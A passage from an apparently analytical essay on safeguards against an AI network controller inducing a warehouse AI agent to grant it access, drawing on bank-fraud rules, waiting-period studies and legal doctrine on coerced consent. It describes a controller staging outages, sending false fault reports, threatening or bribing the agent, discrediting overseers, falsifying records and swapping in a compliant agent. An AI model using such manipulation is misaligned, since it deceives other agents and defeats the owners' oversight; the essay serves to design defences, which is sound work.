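Warnings seem to do little once the customer believes the story. UK Finance says that people who think an investment firm is genuine are likely to pay regardless of warnings. This industry judgement is plausible, though banks have an interest in showing that they can't stop fraud alone. A customer who is warned that investment scams are common still doesn't know whether this investment is one. The warehouse agent would be in the same position if the gate displayed "Controllers sometimes invent faults" before every signature. It would also see the message before repairs of real faults, and would soon have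 no reason to act on it.

### Making the banks pay

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of APP fraud. The rule covers payments between UK accounts by individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, compared the first year of the rule with April to December 2023. The value of scams sent through the UK's main instant payment system was about 21% lower under the rule, equivalent to £73 million a year. Fraud fell most at the firms that previously had the most. Firms reimbursed 65% of losses, up from 54%. Preventing fraud and handling claims cost them an extra £44 million to £56 million a year.

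The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and Frontier Economics concludes only that the rule caused at least part of the fall. The Payment Systems Regulator is less careful and attributes the whole fall to the rule in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*.

UK Finance's figures rose over roughly the same period because UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closed the claim, whereas Frontier Economics dates it by when the payment happened. Many claims closed in 2025 came from older scams, since a victim of an investment scam may take 18 months to report it. To make the comparison fair, Frontier Economics counted only the value of scams reported within six months. UK Finance objects that this misses slow frauds such as romance and investment scams, and Frontier Economics accepts that it can't draw conclusions about those.

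The improvement may not have lasted. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m* (2026) reports that losses to purchase scams rose by 24% in the first half of 2026. Buyers tend to notice fairly soon that a parcel hasn't arrived, so late reporting is unlikely to explain all the increase. Some fraud also appears to have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as transfers abroad.

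The rule's most useful feature for a request gate is that it makes firms pay for frauds they didn't commit. Receiving banks used to have little financial reason to look for criminals among their own account holders. Once they owed half of each loss, many began to monitor incoming payments more closely. One bank said that without the policy it would not have made major changes in this area alongside another large programme. The company that runs the network controller is in a similar position to a receiving bank. If it owed half the cost of every induced request, it would have a reason to look for such requests in its own records, which the warehouse can't see.

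Reimbursement could also make victims careless, just as compensation for every unneeded session might make an agent careless. Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in consumers' behavior affected the level of fraud. But only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and the rest couldn't have taken more risks because of a protection they hadn't heard of. An AI agent would know about the compensation rule because it would be in the agent's instructions.

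### Delaying a payment or blocking it

A British bank generally used to have until the end of the next business day to make or refuse a payment. Since 30 October 2024, it can take longer if, by that deadline, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. Regulation Tomorrow's legal summary, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), adds that the bank must need the time to question the customer or a relevant third party, and may delay no longer than necessary. The government's announcement, *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*, gives the limit as an additional 72 hours. The suspected person may be the payee, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's page on the same regulations. The equivalent at a request gate would be holding a request because the controller was under suspicion.

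Nobody appears to have measured the effect of these delays separately from that of other changes. One firm told Frontier Economics that its losses were around half its own forecast. It had begun to hold some high-risk payments, but it had also introduced new machine-learning models, clearer warnings and closer checks on incoming money.

Frontier Economics' interviews suggest that what happens during a delay matters. Specialist staff often had to talk to the customer directly and help them reassess the payment, which the firms called "breaking the spell". Bank branch staff can call the police under the Banking Protocol scheme. UK Finance says the scheme prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025 through 12,034 emergency calls.

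Some customers still insist on paying after the bank and the police have explained the fraud. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 lets the police order banks to restrict a person's transactions if an officer reasonably believes that the person is about to send money to a scammer. The police are meant to do so only as a last resort, after other attempts to convince the person have failed. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for 30 days each. The account holder can appeal to the Commissioner of Police and can ask for money for legitimate needs such as living expenses.

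The Singapore law doesn't depend on the victim changing their mind. At a request gate, the equivalent would be someone, perhaps the building's owner, who could keep the gate closed even if the warehouse agent had read the evidence and still wanted the network controller's help. Unlike a warning or a short delay, this would protect an agent that firmly believes something false. But the agent's request would no longer be enough to open its own domain. The owner would also sometimes be wrong, and a controller that couldn't persuade the owner to let it in might try to discredit the owner's judgement. The owner's power to refuse is easier to justify for one suspicious request than as a routine second approval.

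### Evidence that waiting works

A cooling-off period is a compulsory wait before a request takes effect, or a period in which the person who made the request can withdraw it. The evidence for the two versions differs considerably.

American consumers who buy certain goods from a door-to-door salesperson have three business days to cancel. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern examined rights like this using a survey of businesses that had to offer them, and called the protection illusory. The businesses reported that customers rarely cancelled, though their records may have been imperfect. A low cancellation rate could mean that most customers were happy with what they had bought, or that they had forgotten the right, found it embarrassing to use, or still believed what the salesperson had told them.

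Compulsory waits have better evidence, although it comes from a very different setting. In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (2017), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin studied American state laws that make a buyer wait before taking a handgun home. They compared gun deaths before and after every change in these laws since 1970, in states that changed their laws and states that didn't. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%. Gun suicides fell by 7–11%, depending on what else the researchers controlled for.

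A state that chooses to introduce a waiting period may be changing in other ways too, so the researchers also studied a 1994 federal law that imposed a temporary waiting period on states without one. Gun homicides fell in those states as well. The federal law also required background checks, which makes the effect of the wait harder to isolate, but the results of the two methods support each other.

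A handgun waiting period delays every buyer, but a cooling-off period for door-to-door sales helps only customers who act to cancel. This suggests that a request should lapse unless the inviting agent renews it after the wait. If it took effect automatically unless withdrawn, the safeguard would depend on the agent acting to withdraw it, and Sovern's customers rarely acted to cancel.

The gun studies still give little reason to expect a 17% fall in induced requests. Anger and despair often pass in a few days, but the network controller, unlike a gun dealer, has a reason to prolong the warehouse agent's worry.

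It is also unclear what cooling off would mean for an AI agent. A person who agreed in a panic may feel calmer in the morning, but a language model that reads the same fault report and sensor readings a day later will usually reach the same decision. The wait may only delay the mistake unless the agent receives new information in the meantime.

### How long persuasion lasts

For human agents, experiments on political persuasion give a rough idea of how much influence a waiting period would remove. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 people in the UK, using 19 language models and covering 707 political issues. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month after a conversation, between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in their opinions remained.

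If 40% of the effect remains after 30 days and it shrinks by the same proportion each day, about 91% would remain after the 72 hours a British bank may add to a payment (0.4^(3/30)), and about 88% after four days. Persuasion may well fade faster at first than this assumes, which would make a short wait more useful. But the effect was still present after a month, even though nobody was trying to maintain it.

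In an earlier experiment, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a language model argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. This shows that an argument's effect can outlast any practical cooling-off period if the argument gives people specific reasons that they find convincing. A detailed false report about a router would give such reasons to a site manager who couldn't check it. However, the model in the experiment mostly gave people accurate facts, so the result doesn't show that the effect of a lie would last as long.

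Holding an opinion is also different from deciding to grant access. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to that decision, donations of real money, and found that AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising them. A donation, like a request, commits the person as soon as they make it. If a controller can get someone to make a request within one conversation, a waiting period before the request takes effect at least gives someone else the chance to intervene.

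### When a wait is worth the delay

A waiting period makes some induced requests lapse but delays every needed repair. Suppose half of all requests to the network controller are warranted, the rest are induced, and a wait makes 20% of the induced ones lapse. Suppose also that an unneeded intervention costs the warehouse 100 and each day of delay to a needed one costs 5.

Out of 100 requests, 50 are induced, and the wait makes 10 of them lapse, which saves 1,000. The other 50 are needed, and delaying all of them costs 250 a day. The wait therefore saves more than it costs if it lasts less than four days.

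In general, the longest wait worth having, in days, is

*d* = *iLH* / ((1 − *i*)*c*),

where *i* is the share of requests that are induced, *L* the share of those that lapse, *H* the harm of an unneeded intervention and *c* the daily cost of delaying a needed one. With the numbers above, this is (0.5 × 0.2 × 100) / (0.5 × 5) = 4.

The wait stops being worthwhile at four days, and the best wait is usually shorter. If 12% of induced requests lapse after one day, 18% after two and 20% after four, the net gains are 350, 400 and 0, so two days is the best of the three.

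The result depends heavily on how common induced requests are. If only 1% are induced, 10,000 requests include 100 induced ones. The wait makes 20 of those lapse, which saves 2,000, but it also delays 9,900 needed repairs, which costs 49,500 for each day of waiting. The longest worthwhile wait is therefore 58 minutes.

Applying the wait only to suspicious requests helps. The conversation monitor described earlier would flag 90 of the induced requests and 495 of the needed ones. Delaying only those requests would be worthwhile if the wait were no longer than about 17 hours. British banks similarly need reasonable grounds for suspicion before they can use the extra time. Frontier Economics found that the added friction fell mainly on higher-risk payments, with no clear sign that people were using instant payments less.

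### How a staged crisis attacks the wait

An emergency raises the cost of delay. If each day without a needed repair costs 50 instead of 5, delaying the 50 needed repairs costs 2,500 a day. The wait then saves more than it costs only if it lasts less than 0.4 days, or about nine and a half hours.

The network controller can induce a request by cutting the warehouse's bandwidth. The outage gives the agent a reason to ask for help and makes waiting expensive, so a designer who considers only the cost of delay will shorten the wait when the controller has interfered. If all the induced requests come from staged outages, and the controller prolongs each outage until it gains access, the warehouse loses 50 a day in those cases as well. The limit then falls to less than five hours.

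Even this assumes that 20% of the induced requests lapse. An agent that believes a false report might learn the truth during the wait and drop its request. But in a staged outage the scanners really are failing, and they will still be failing the next day, so the agent still has a reason to ask for help. If no requests lapse, a waiting period of any length delays help without preventing any induced requests from going through.

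A long wait could still discourage the controller from staging a crisis, because it would have to keep the outage going. In the earlier example, staging a crisis reduced the controller's payoff by 0.1 and raised the chance of a request from 20% to 90%, with access worth 1. Suppose staging now reduces the payoff by 0.1 for each day of the wait. With a four-day wait, staging is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, still more than the 0.2 the controller would get by being honest. The wait would have to exceed seven days to remove the incentive. By then the warehouse would have lost 350, more than three times the cost of letting the controller in.

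### Silence during the wait

A waiting period works better if the controller is forbidden to contact the inviting agent until it ends. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and returned to their bank because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. Bank staff called the police, who arrested the roofers. A pause would have achieved much less if the customers had spent it with the roofers.

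A gate can enforce silence more easily than a bank can, because it can block or hold the controller's messages. An honest controller might have something useful to add, such as a warning that the fault is getting worse, and it could send this to the gate, which would pass it first to the building's owner or technician. The delay would be a small drawback, but someone other than the warehouse agent would see any new pressure.

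Silence during the wait has less effect on a controller that plans ahead. Before the wait begins, the controller can tell the agent that the technician will probably find nothing wrong because the fault is intermittent. If that happens, the agent may treat the result as confirmation of the controller's claim. The gate should therefore pass the earlier conversation to whoever checks the request. Silence, like a general ban on communication, also does nothing about bandwidth.

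### Bringing in outside information

A wait is much more valuable if someone uses it to check whether the request is justified. Suppose the site's technician takes a day to examine the scanners and exposes 60% of the induced requests. Out of 100 requests, this stops 30 unneeded interventions and saves 3,000, while the delay costs 250. Even for emergencies that cost 50 a day each, a two-hour check would cost only about 208 in total. The wait should last as long as the check requires, as it does under the British rule.

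Payment firms already look for evidence that the customer doesn't have. UK Finance describes a scheme in which mobile networks send banks real-time signals to help detect scams. The warehouse could similarly use an independent meter on its line, or a second opinion from an adviser with its own sensors. For people, independent legal advice can serve a similar purpose.

Unlike a human, an AI agent can be copied, so the gate could have a fresh copy of the warehouse agent decide the case from the sensor readings alone, without the controller's messages. This would take seconds. If the copy saw no need for a repair, the request would depend on what the controller had said, and the gate could hold it for the technician. Requests prompted by honest warnings would also fail this test, so a failure should lead to a check rather than a refusal. The test would miss a staged outage, because the copy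 would see the same failing scanners.

### Starting with steps that someone can undo

The warehouse can also reduce the cost of delay. If a spare connection keeps its most important deliveries moving, the daily cost in an emergency might fall from 50 to 10, which would raise the longest worthwhile wait from 0.4 days to two. The spare connection helps even if the agent can't tell that the outage was staged, and it gives the agent less reason to ask for help.

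The gate could instead admit the controller immediately for a limited first step, such as changing one setting that the gate automatically restores after an hour, and make it wait for full access. This works for changes that the gate can reverse with a saved copy of the settings. It doesn't work for copied data, because the gate can end a session in which the controller reads the router's records but can't erase what the controller has already read. Money is also hard to recover. According to Frontier Economics, banks that had sent payments to scammers recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

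Small first steps may also build trust that the controller hasn't earned. Romance fraudsters ask for modest sums before large ones, and the early payments may not look unusual to the bank. A controller could similarly carry out five harmless repairs to make the agent less careful about the sixth. The gate should therefore apply the same wait and check to a request for full access as it would to a first request, however well the small repairs went.

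### Emergency exceptions

Some emergencies can't wait two hours, so a gate will probably need an exception. But if the controller can trigger the exception, the gate may be worse than having no wait, because the induced requests would all go through as emergencies while ordinary repairs would still have to wait. In the first example, the warehouse would pay 250 a day and save nothing.

A safer exception would depend on conditions the controller can't create or report. An instrument outside its control would have to confirm the emergency, and the gate would not allow the exception if the emergency followed an unexplained drop in bandwidth. This rule would sometimes block help after genuine congestion, so the warehouse would need another source of emergency help, such as its technician.

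The gate could also require the controller to do whatever it can from outside first. If the warehouse has lost bandwidth, the controller can restore the guaranteed minimum without entering the router. A controller that says it can't restore the line but could fix everything from inside the warehouse's systems should have to explain why. This rule places little burden on an honest controller, and it removes the usual reward for staging an outage. A controller that had damaged the router's settings during an earlier session could still get around the rule.

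The exception can also be narrow in what it permits. Under Singapore's law, someone whose account is restricted can ask for living expenses, which meets an urgent need without reopening the account to the scammer. An emergency capability could similarly allow the controller only to restore the last working settings. It would expire within minutes, and the full repair would go through the ordinary waiting period.

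Finally, someone should review every use of the exception the next day and compare how often each site uses it. If the forty-one sites averaged one use a year and the warehouse had six, all after losses of bandwidth, the owner would have good reason to suspend the exception there until someone had examined the controller's records.

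## Legal and historical cases of induced invitations

International law has something like a request gate for armed forces, called intervention by invitation. A state normally may not use force on another state's territory, but it may send troops in when that state's government asks for them. In a 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice accepted that a government can invite foreign forces but that rebels can't. As at the warehouse, the rule gives a state that wants to intervene a reason to obtain an invitation.

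### What makes consent valid

The basic rule is Article 20 of the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries*, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. If a state gives valid consent to another state's act, the act does not wrong the consenting state, as long as it stays within the limits of that consent.

According to the Commission's commentary, consent is valid only if the state gave it freely and actually expressed it, through someone with the authority to do so. Consent given after the act may waive a complaint, but it doesn't make the act lawful from the start. Error, fraud, corruption and coercion can make consent invalid, and the commentary refers to the law of treaties on these grounds. An invitation need not be a treaty, so the treaty rules are only a guide.

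Those rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The last column of the table is an analogy and not part of the law.

| Article | How someone obtained the consent | Effect | Nearest case at the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Fraud by another negotiating state | The deceived state may treat its consent as invalid | The controller sends a false fault report |
| 50 | Corruption of the state's representative by another negotiating state | The state may treat its consent as invalid | The controller offers the agent something that benefits the agent but not the warehouse |
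| 51 | Acts or threats against the representative | The consent has no legal effect | The controller threatens to have the agent replaced |
| 52 | Threat or use of force that breaches the UN Charter | The treaty is void | The controller threatens to throttle the line |

Corruption is a fifth method of inducing a request. Suppose the warehouse's owner scores its agent on how many hours the scanners work. The controller could offer to keep the scanners running all month in return for a router session that exposes the owner's data. An agent that accepted would raise its score at the owner's expense, without having been deceived or frightened.

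The comparison with Article 52 is loose, because throttling a warehouse is closer to economic pressure than to military force. The Charter's ban covers military force, and states rejected proposals to extend it to economic pressure. None of the four articles deals directly with a one-sided argument or a staged crisis, although a state that hides its own part in causing a crisis might be committing fraud.

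Distefano's *Article 51 Coercion of a Representative of a State*, a legal commentary, explains that the rule on representatives is narrow. It covers threats to a negotiator's life, family, reputation or career, and the negotiator must actually have felt fear. A threat to bomb the negotiator's country falls under Article 52 instead. The threat need not be the only reason for signing, and it doesn't matter who made it, so a state can't escape the rule by having someone else make the threat. But the state that claims coercion has to prove it.

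Distefano also uses a distinction made by Roman lawyers. A person whose hand is forced across the page has not consented at all, while a person who signs out of fear has consented, but defectively. An induced request corresponds to the second case, whereas authorization checks deal well with the digital version of the first, a forged signature.

A treaty that a negotiator signs under threat can still be valid if a parliament must then ratify it, because Article 51 applies only if somebody coerces the parliament as well. During the eighteenth-century partitions of Poland, the partitioning powers coerced the Polish assembly by surrounding it with troops. Nobody has settled how many members of an assembly must be under threat before its vote stops counting. According to two legal scholars whom Distefano cites, a parliament that ratifies without knowing about the threat to the negotiator may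 be a victim of fraud. A second approver at a request gate has the same two weaknesses, since the controller can pressure it or leave it ignorant of how the first approver came to sign.

### President Hácha, March 1939

Early on 15 March 1939, President Emil Hácha of Czechoslovakia signed a document in Berlin that placed Bohemia and Moravia under German protection. The text described him as freely and confidently entrusting his people's fate to Hitler to secure calm and order.

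In the accounts Distefano collects, Hitler threatened Hácha personally and threatened to bomb Prague to obtain the signature. According to the French ambassador, the ministers Göring and Ribbentrop chased Hácha and his foreign minister around the table where the documents lay and put pens in their hands. The personal threats fall under what is now Article 51 and the threat to Prague under Article 52. Germany had also helped cause the disorder it claimed to be settling. Days earlier, Hitler had brought about a meeting of the Slovak assembly, which hurriedly declared Slovakia independent.

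This is the clearest of the three cases because the signatory was the head of state and the coercion was blatant. France and the Soviet Union immediately contested the document's validity. Germany nevertheless occupied the country until its defeat in 1945.

### The letter of August 1968

In August 1968, five senior Czechoslovak communists who opposed their own party's reforms secretly gave Soviet leaders a letter asking the Soviet Union to intervene with every means it had. Soviet leaders had wanted such a letter and had encouraged the five to write it. On the night of 20 August, Soviet and allied troops invaded, and the Soviet news agency announced, without naming anyone, that Czechoslovak party and government leaders had asked for help.

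The five signatories seem to have written the letter willingly, but they had no authority to invite a foreign army. The party leadership declared that night that the troops had come without the knowledge of the president, the prime minister or the head of the national assembly. A request gate would have rejected the letter because none of the five was authorized to open it.

The Soviet Union then obtained consent from people who did have authority. Soviet forces took the country's leaders to Moscow, where they accepted Soviet terms, and a treaty later in 1968 allowed Soviet troops to stay. Distefano lists this treaty among those that coercion of a state's representatives may have affected. An authorization check would stop the first request, which was apparently made freely by people without authority, but would accept the second even though it was probably not made freely.

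Czechoslovakia's foreign minister had told the UN Security Council that nobody had invited the troops. Within days, after the talks in Moscow, his country asked the Council to drop the matter. A controller that can induce a request may also be able to induce the withdrawal of a complaint, so the lack of a complaint from a site after a suspicious session isn't enough reason to close the case.

The letter remained in a secret Soviet archive until Russia gave it to the Czechoslovak government in 1992, a year after the last Soviet troops had left. The names of the signatories came out too late to affect the intervention, although it was clear in 1968 that the government had not issued the invitation.

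### Afghanistan, December 1979

The Afghan case is harder because Afghanistan's communist government, facing an uprising, made repeated and genuine requests for Soviet troops during 1979. In March the Soviet leadership refused to send combat forces. Hafizullah Amin, who seized power in September, continued to ask for troops, and when large Soviet forces arrived in December he appears to have believed they had come to support him. On 27 December Soviet forces attacked his palace and killed him. They replaced him with Babrak Karmal, whom they had brought back from exile, and Karmal's government then announced that it had asked for Soviet help.

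Amin had the best claim to be able to invite Soviet troops, but under Article 20 his consent covered only acts within its limits, which did not include killing him. Karmal, who owed his position to the troops, made his request after they had arrived. The Soviet Union therefore needed Amin's authority for the troops to enter and Karmal's agreement to what they did afterward.

A network controller could do something similar with a valid token. During a router session, it might alter the warehouse agent's software or replace the agent with a more compliant one, which would then sign all later requests with the right key. The gate's scope limits should prevent this, but a designer should plan for their failure. If the agent's software or key changes during the controller's session, the gate should accept no further requests until the owner confirms the change through a separate channel.

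In January 1980, the UN General Assembly voted 104 to 18 to call for the immediate withdrawal of foreign troops from Afghanistan. Soviet troops left in February 1989, after nine years of war and a negotiated settlement. The fuller record of Afghan requests and Soviet decisions emerged mainly after Soviet archives opened in the early 1990s.

### What legal invalidity changed

The table separates the question of authority from the question of freedom.

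| Consent | Could this person give it? | Was it free? |
|---|---|---|
| Hácha's signature, 1939 | As head of state, he had the strongest claim to | No |
| The five communists' letter, 1968 | No | Apparently |
| The treaty on Soviet troops, 1968 | Yes | Probably not |
| Amin's requests, 1979 | Yes, if anyone could | Apparently, but for a different intervention |
| Karmal's request, 1979 | Doubtful | Doubtful, since he depended on the troops |

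In all three cases, the troops left because of military defeat or a change in the intervener's own politics and interests, not because of a finding that the consent was invalid. The cases show that a strong intervener can ignore the law even when other governments know at once that something is wrong. They were chosen because they are notorious, so they can't show how often the law deters states from arranging invitations.

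Part of the reason, Distefano explains, is that even a treaty void from the beginning does not lapse by itself, because the state that challenges it must follow a procedure. The British lawyer Humphrey Waldock, who guided the drafting, worried that states would otherwise declare inconvenient treaties void on their own judgement, with no international judge to correct them.

Older examples follow the same pattern. In 1526 Francis I of France, a prisoner of the emperor Charles V, signed the Treaty of Madrid and gave up Burgundy. France had recorded its objections the day before he signed, and it never carried out the treaty, which it could refuse to do because its king was free again. Charles IV of Spain and his son signed treaties giving up their throne to Napoleon in 1808. Those treaties, by contrast, clearly lost their force only after Napoleon's defeat at Leipzig in 1813.

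Two features of Article 51 would still be useful at a request gate. First, a state that has escaped coercion can't approve the old treaty afterwards, though it can make a new one in the same terms. This prevents a coercer from using the same pressure to get the first agreement confirmed. A gate could cancel a request that turns out to be induced and require a fresh one, even if the agent says it would have asked anyway. Second, any state that is a party to the treaty or helped negotiate it may challenge it, not just the victim. The other forty sites could similarly be allowed to challenge the warehouse's request, which would help if the warehouse agent were too dependent or misinformed to complain.

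### Undue influence

English courts deal with the same problem between people, but they can enforce their decisions. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can set aside a gift or contract that one person obtained by abusing influence over another. The main modern judgment, from the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which lawyers call *Etridge (No 2)*. In seven of the eight appeals it covered, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's business debts. The bank later tried to take the house, and the wife said that her husband had obtained her signature by undue influence.

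Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, took his central question, "how the intention was produced", from an 1807 judgment. This question covers more than whether the person understood the document, because someone may know exactly what they are giving away and still be acting under another person's influence.

Nobody else was usually in the room, so the court works from two facts that it can establish from outside.

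1. The person trusted the other party to look after their affairs, or the other party had gained a dominant position over them.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because ordinary motives don't readily account for it.

If the weaker party proves both, the court may infer undue influence unless the stronger party produces evidence against it. Lawyers call this a shift in the evidential burden, but the weaker party must still prove the case as a whole.

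In an 1881 case, a father who was short of money got his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance for his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of improper pressure by the father. But the children were still under his control and seemed to know nothing of business, so he had to show that they had acted freely. He didn't come to court, and the children won.

The second fact keeps the rule from applying too widely. Without it, as Lord Nicholls points out, the law would treat every birthday present from a child to a parent as suspect. The worse the transaction is for the weaker party, the stronger the explanation must be. A wife's guarantee of her husband's debts does not normally call for one, because his business often supports the family. The House of Lords also allowed a husband some exaggeration in describing his hopes for the business, but not inaccuracy about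 what his wife is signing. A controller's messages would need roughly the same line between enthusiasm and deception.

In some relationships the weaker party doesn't have to prove trust. The law presumes that a solicitor has influence over a client and a doctor over a patient. The solicitor or doctor can't dispute having that influence, but can still show that they didn't abuse it.

Whether the inference holds depends on the facts. Financial Remedies Journal's *Enal v Singh & Ors (Trinidad and Tobago) [2022] UKPC 13* reports a case before the Privy Council, a British court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries. The court upheld a finding of undue influence because a power of attorney helped to establish a relationship of trust and there was no satisfactory explanation for a sale far below market value. *Undue reticence on undue influence* discusses another Privy Council case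 from 2022, in which the judges saw no reason to overturn a finding that the evidence would have rebutted any presumption of undue influence.

### Why the burden makes a difference

A court, unlike an authorization check, can look beyond the signed document and require the stronger party, which usually knows more about what happened, to supply some of the missing evidence.

Suppose a network's sites make 1,000 requests, of which 20 are induced and the rest are free. Of these, 16 induced requests and 49 free ones have some feature that needs explaining, such as a recent cut in bandwidth. About a quarter of these 65 requests are induced. The controller's records explain 45 of the 49 free requests but only 4 of the 16 induced ones. Of the 16 requests still unexplained, 12 are induced, or three quarters.

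These numbers are invented, and asking for explanations helps only if honest explanations are easier to support than dishonest ones. If the controller could produce false records that accounted for 15 of the 16 induced requests, only 1 of the 5 unexplained requests would be induced. Asking for explanations would then make suspicion less accurate. The father in 1881 had no explanation to offer the judge, but a capable controller would probably always have a plausible one.

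### What the bank has to do

The bank in these cases is in a similar position to the operator of a request gate. It relies on a signature, it did not do the persuading, and it can't observe what happened between husband and wife at home. The House of Lords held that the bank must take steps that make a wrong less likely whenever one partner guarantees the other's debts, even if it has no grounds to suspect the particular couple. The court did not ask banks to find out what had happened, because questioning wives about their marriages would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive, and would outrage many of them.

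A bank that skips these steps can lose its security. Wilberforce Chambers' *Supreme Court hands down judgment in Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* (2025) describes this as still the law, and the case extended the rule to loans made partly for the couple and partly for one of them. According to Estates Gazette's *protecting vulnerable borrowers*, the rule applies if more than a trivial part of the loan pays off one partner's debts. By analogy, a controller couldn't avoid scrutiny by combining a useful repair with something it wanted for itself.

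The main safeguard is independent advice, which banks prefer over explaining the risks themselves. The table lists what *Etridge* requires and, on the right, how a designer might adapt each requirement.

| In *Etridge* | At a request gate |
|---|---|
| The bank writes directly to the wife, explains why it wants her to have advice and asks her to name a solicitor | The gate asks the warehouse's owner to name an adviser, over a channel the controller doesn't run |
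| The bank sends the solicitor the purpose and terms of the loan and the husband's existing debts | The controller's operator sends the fault data, its recent bandwidth decisions and the purpose of the session |
| The solicitor meets the wife without her husband | The adviser consults the agent while the gate holds the controller's messages |
| The solicitor explains the risks, including the loss of her home, and tells her that she has a choice | The adviser sets out what the session permits, what could go wrong and what else might fix the fault |
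| The bank tells the solicitor if it suspects that she has been misled or is not acting freely | The operator passes on any sign that the controller misled the site |
| The solicitor confirms in writing, with her permission, that she has had this advice | The adviser signs a confirmation before the gate opens |

The solicitor generally can't veto the deal. If the deal is bad, the solicitor should tell the wife, but she may go ahead for her own reasons. The solicitor should refuse to act only when it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her. This respects her authority over her own property, much as a request gate is supposed to respect the agent's domain. It also means that good advice can fail to protect her. Lord Bingham, another of the judges, thought the required steps would virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but would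 only reduce the risk that he had coerced her.

The legal advice given to wives had often been poor. The wives' lawyers argued that it was commonly so perfunctory that the system was a charade, and Lord Nicholls called its quality the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals. The House of Lords still let the husband's solicitor advise the wife too, unless there was a conflict of interest, because a separate solicitor would cost too much. That compromise would be harder to defend for an AI agent, because a separate adviser might cost very little to run, and one that also served the controller would give it an obvious way to influence the agent.

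### A similar burden on the controller

No court appears to have applied this doctrine to an AI controller, but the network's contract with its sites could adopt it. All forty-one sites depend on the controller for bandwidth and for information about the regional network, so the contract could presume that the controller influences them, as the law presumes that solicitors influence their clients and doctors their patients. The warehouse would then only have to show that a request called for an explanation, for example because it followed a cut in bandwidth, went far beyond the reported fault, or asked for something the agent had already refused.

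The company that runs the controller would have to produce the controller's messages to the site, reasons for changing the bandwidth and test results, preferably from records that the controller couldn't edit. If the company had no satisfactory evidence, the contract would treat the request as induced. The company would then have to reverse the changes, pay for the damage and give up the right to use anything the controller had learned. This would stop the company from benefiting when its records were missing, though it would not reveal the controller's motives.

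The burden would also give an honest operator a reason to arrange independent advice. A bank that follows the *Etridge* steps can normally rely on the wife's signature, even if her solicitor advised her badly. A contract could give the operator similar protection, unless the operator knew that the adviser had received false information. Without that exception, a controller could deceive the adviser and then use the adviser's confirmation as a defence.

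If the burden made a company explain every warning, the company might tell its controller to send fewer, and sites would then lose honest warnings too. This danger is reduced because the burden applies only when something about the request calls for an explanation, the same requirement that protects birthday presents. A plain warning about a failing switch, followed by a short repair of that switch, shouldn't trigger the burden.

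### Where the comparison breaks down

Courts usually act after the event, often years later. That is tolerable in the *Etridge* cases because the house is still there and a judge can cancel the bank's claim to it. But an AI controller may finish its intervention within a twenty-minute session. A court can then award money, but it can't make leaked information secret again or undo a change that has spread to other systems.

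The wife can also consult a solicitor whom her husband doesn't control. The solicitor owes her professional duties, and she can sue if the advice is negligent. The warehouse's technician may have to use the controller's network to reach the gate, and an AI adviser may have no assets or licence to lose. Someone outside the network would have to employ the adviser and answer for its mistakes.

The largest difference between the legal and historical cases is enforcement. A British bank obeys a court that cancels its mortgage because it cannot keep the house by force. Nobody could make Germany leave Prague in 1939 by pointing out that Hácha had signed under threat. The network controller is more like the bank if its operator can shut it out of the warehouse and keep the other forty sites running. Otherwise, it is more like the occupying state.
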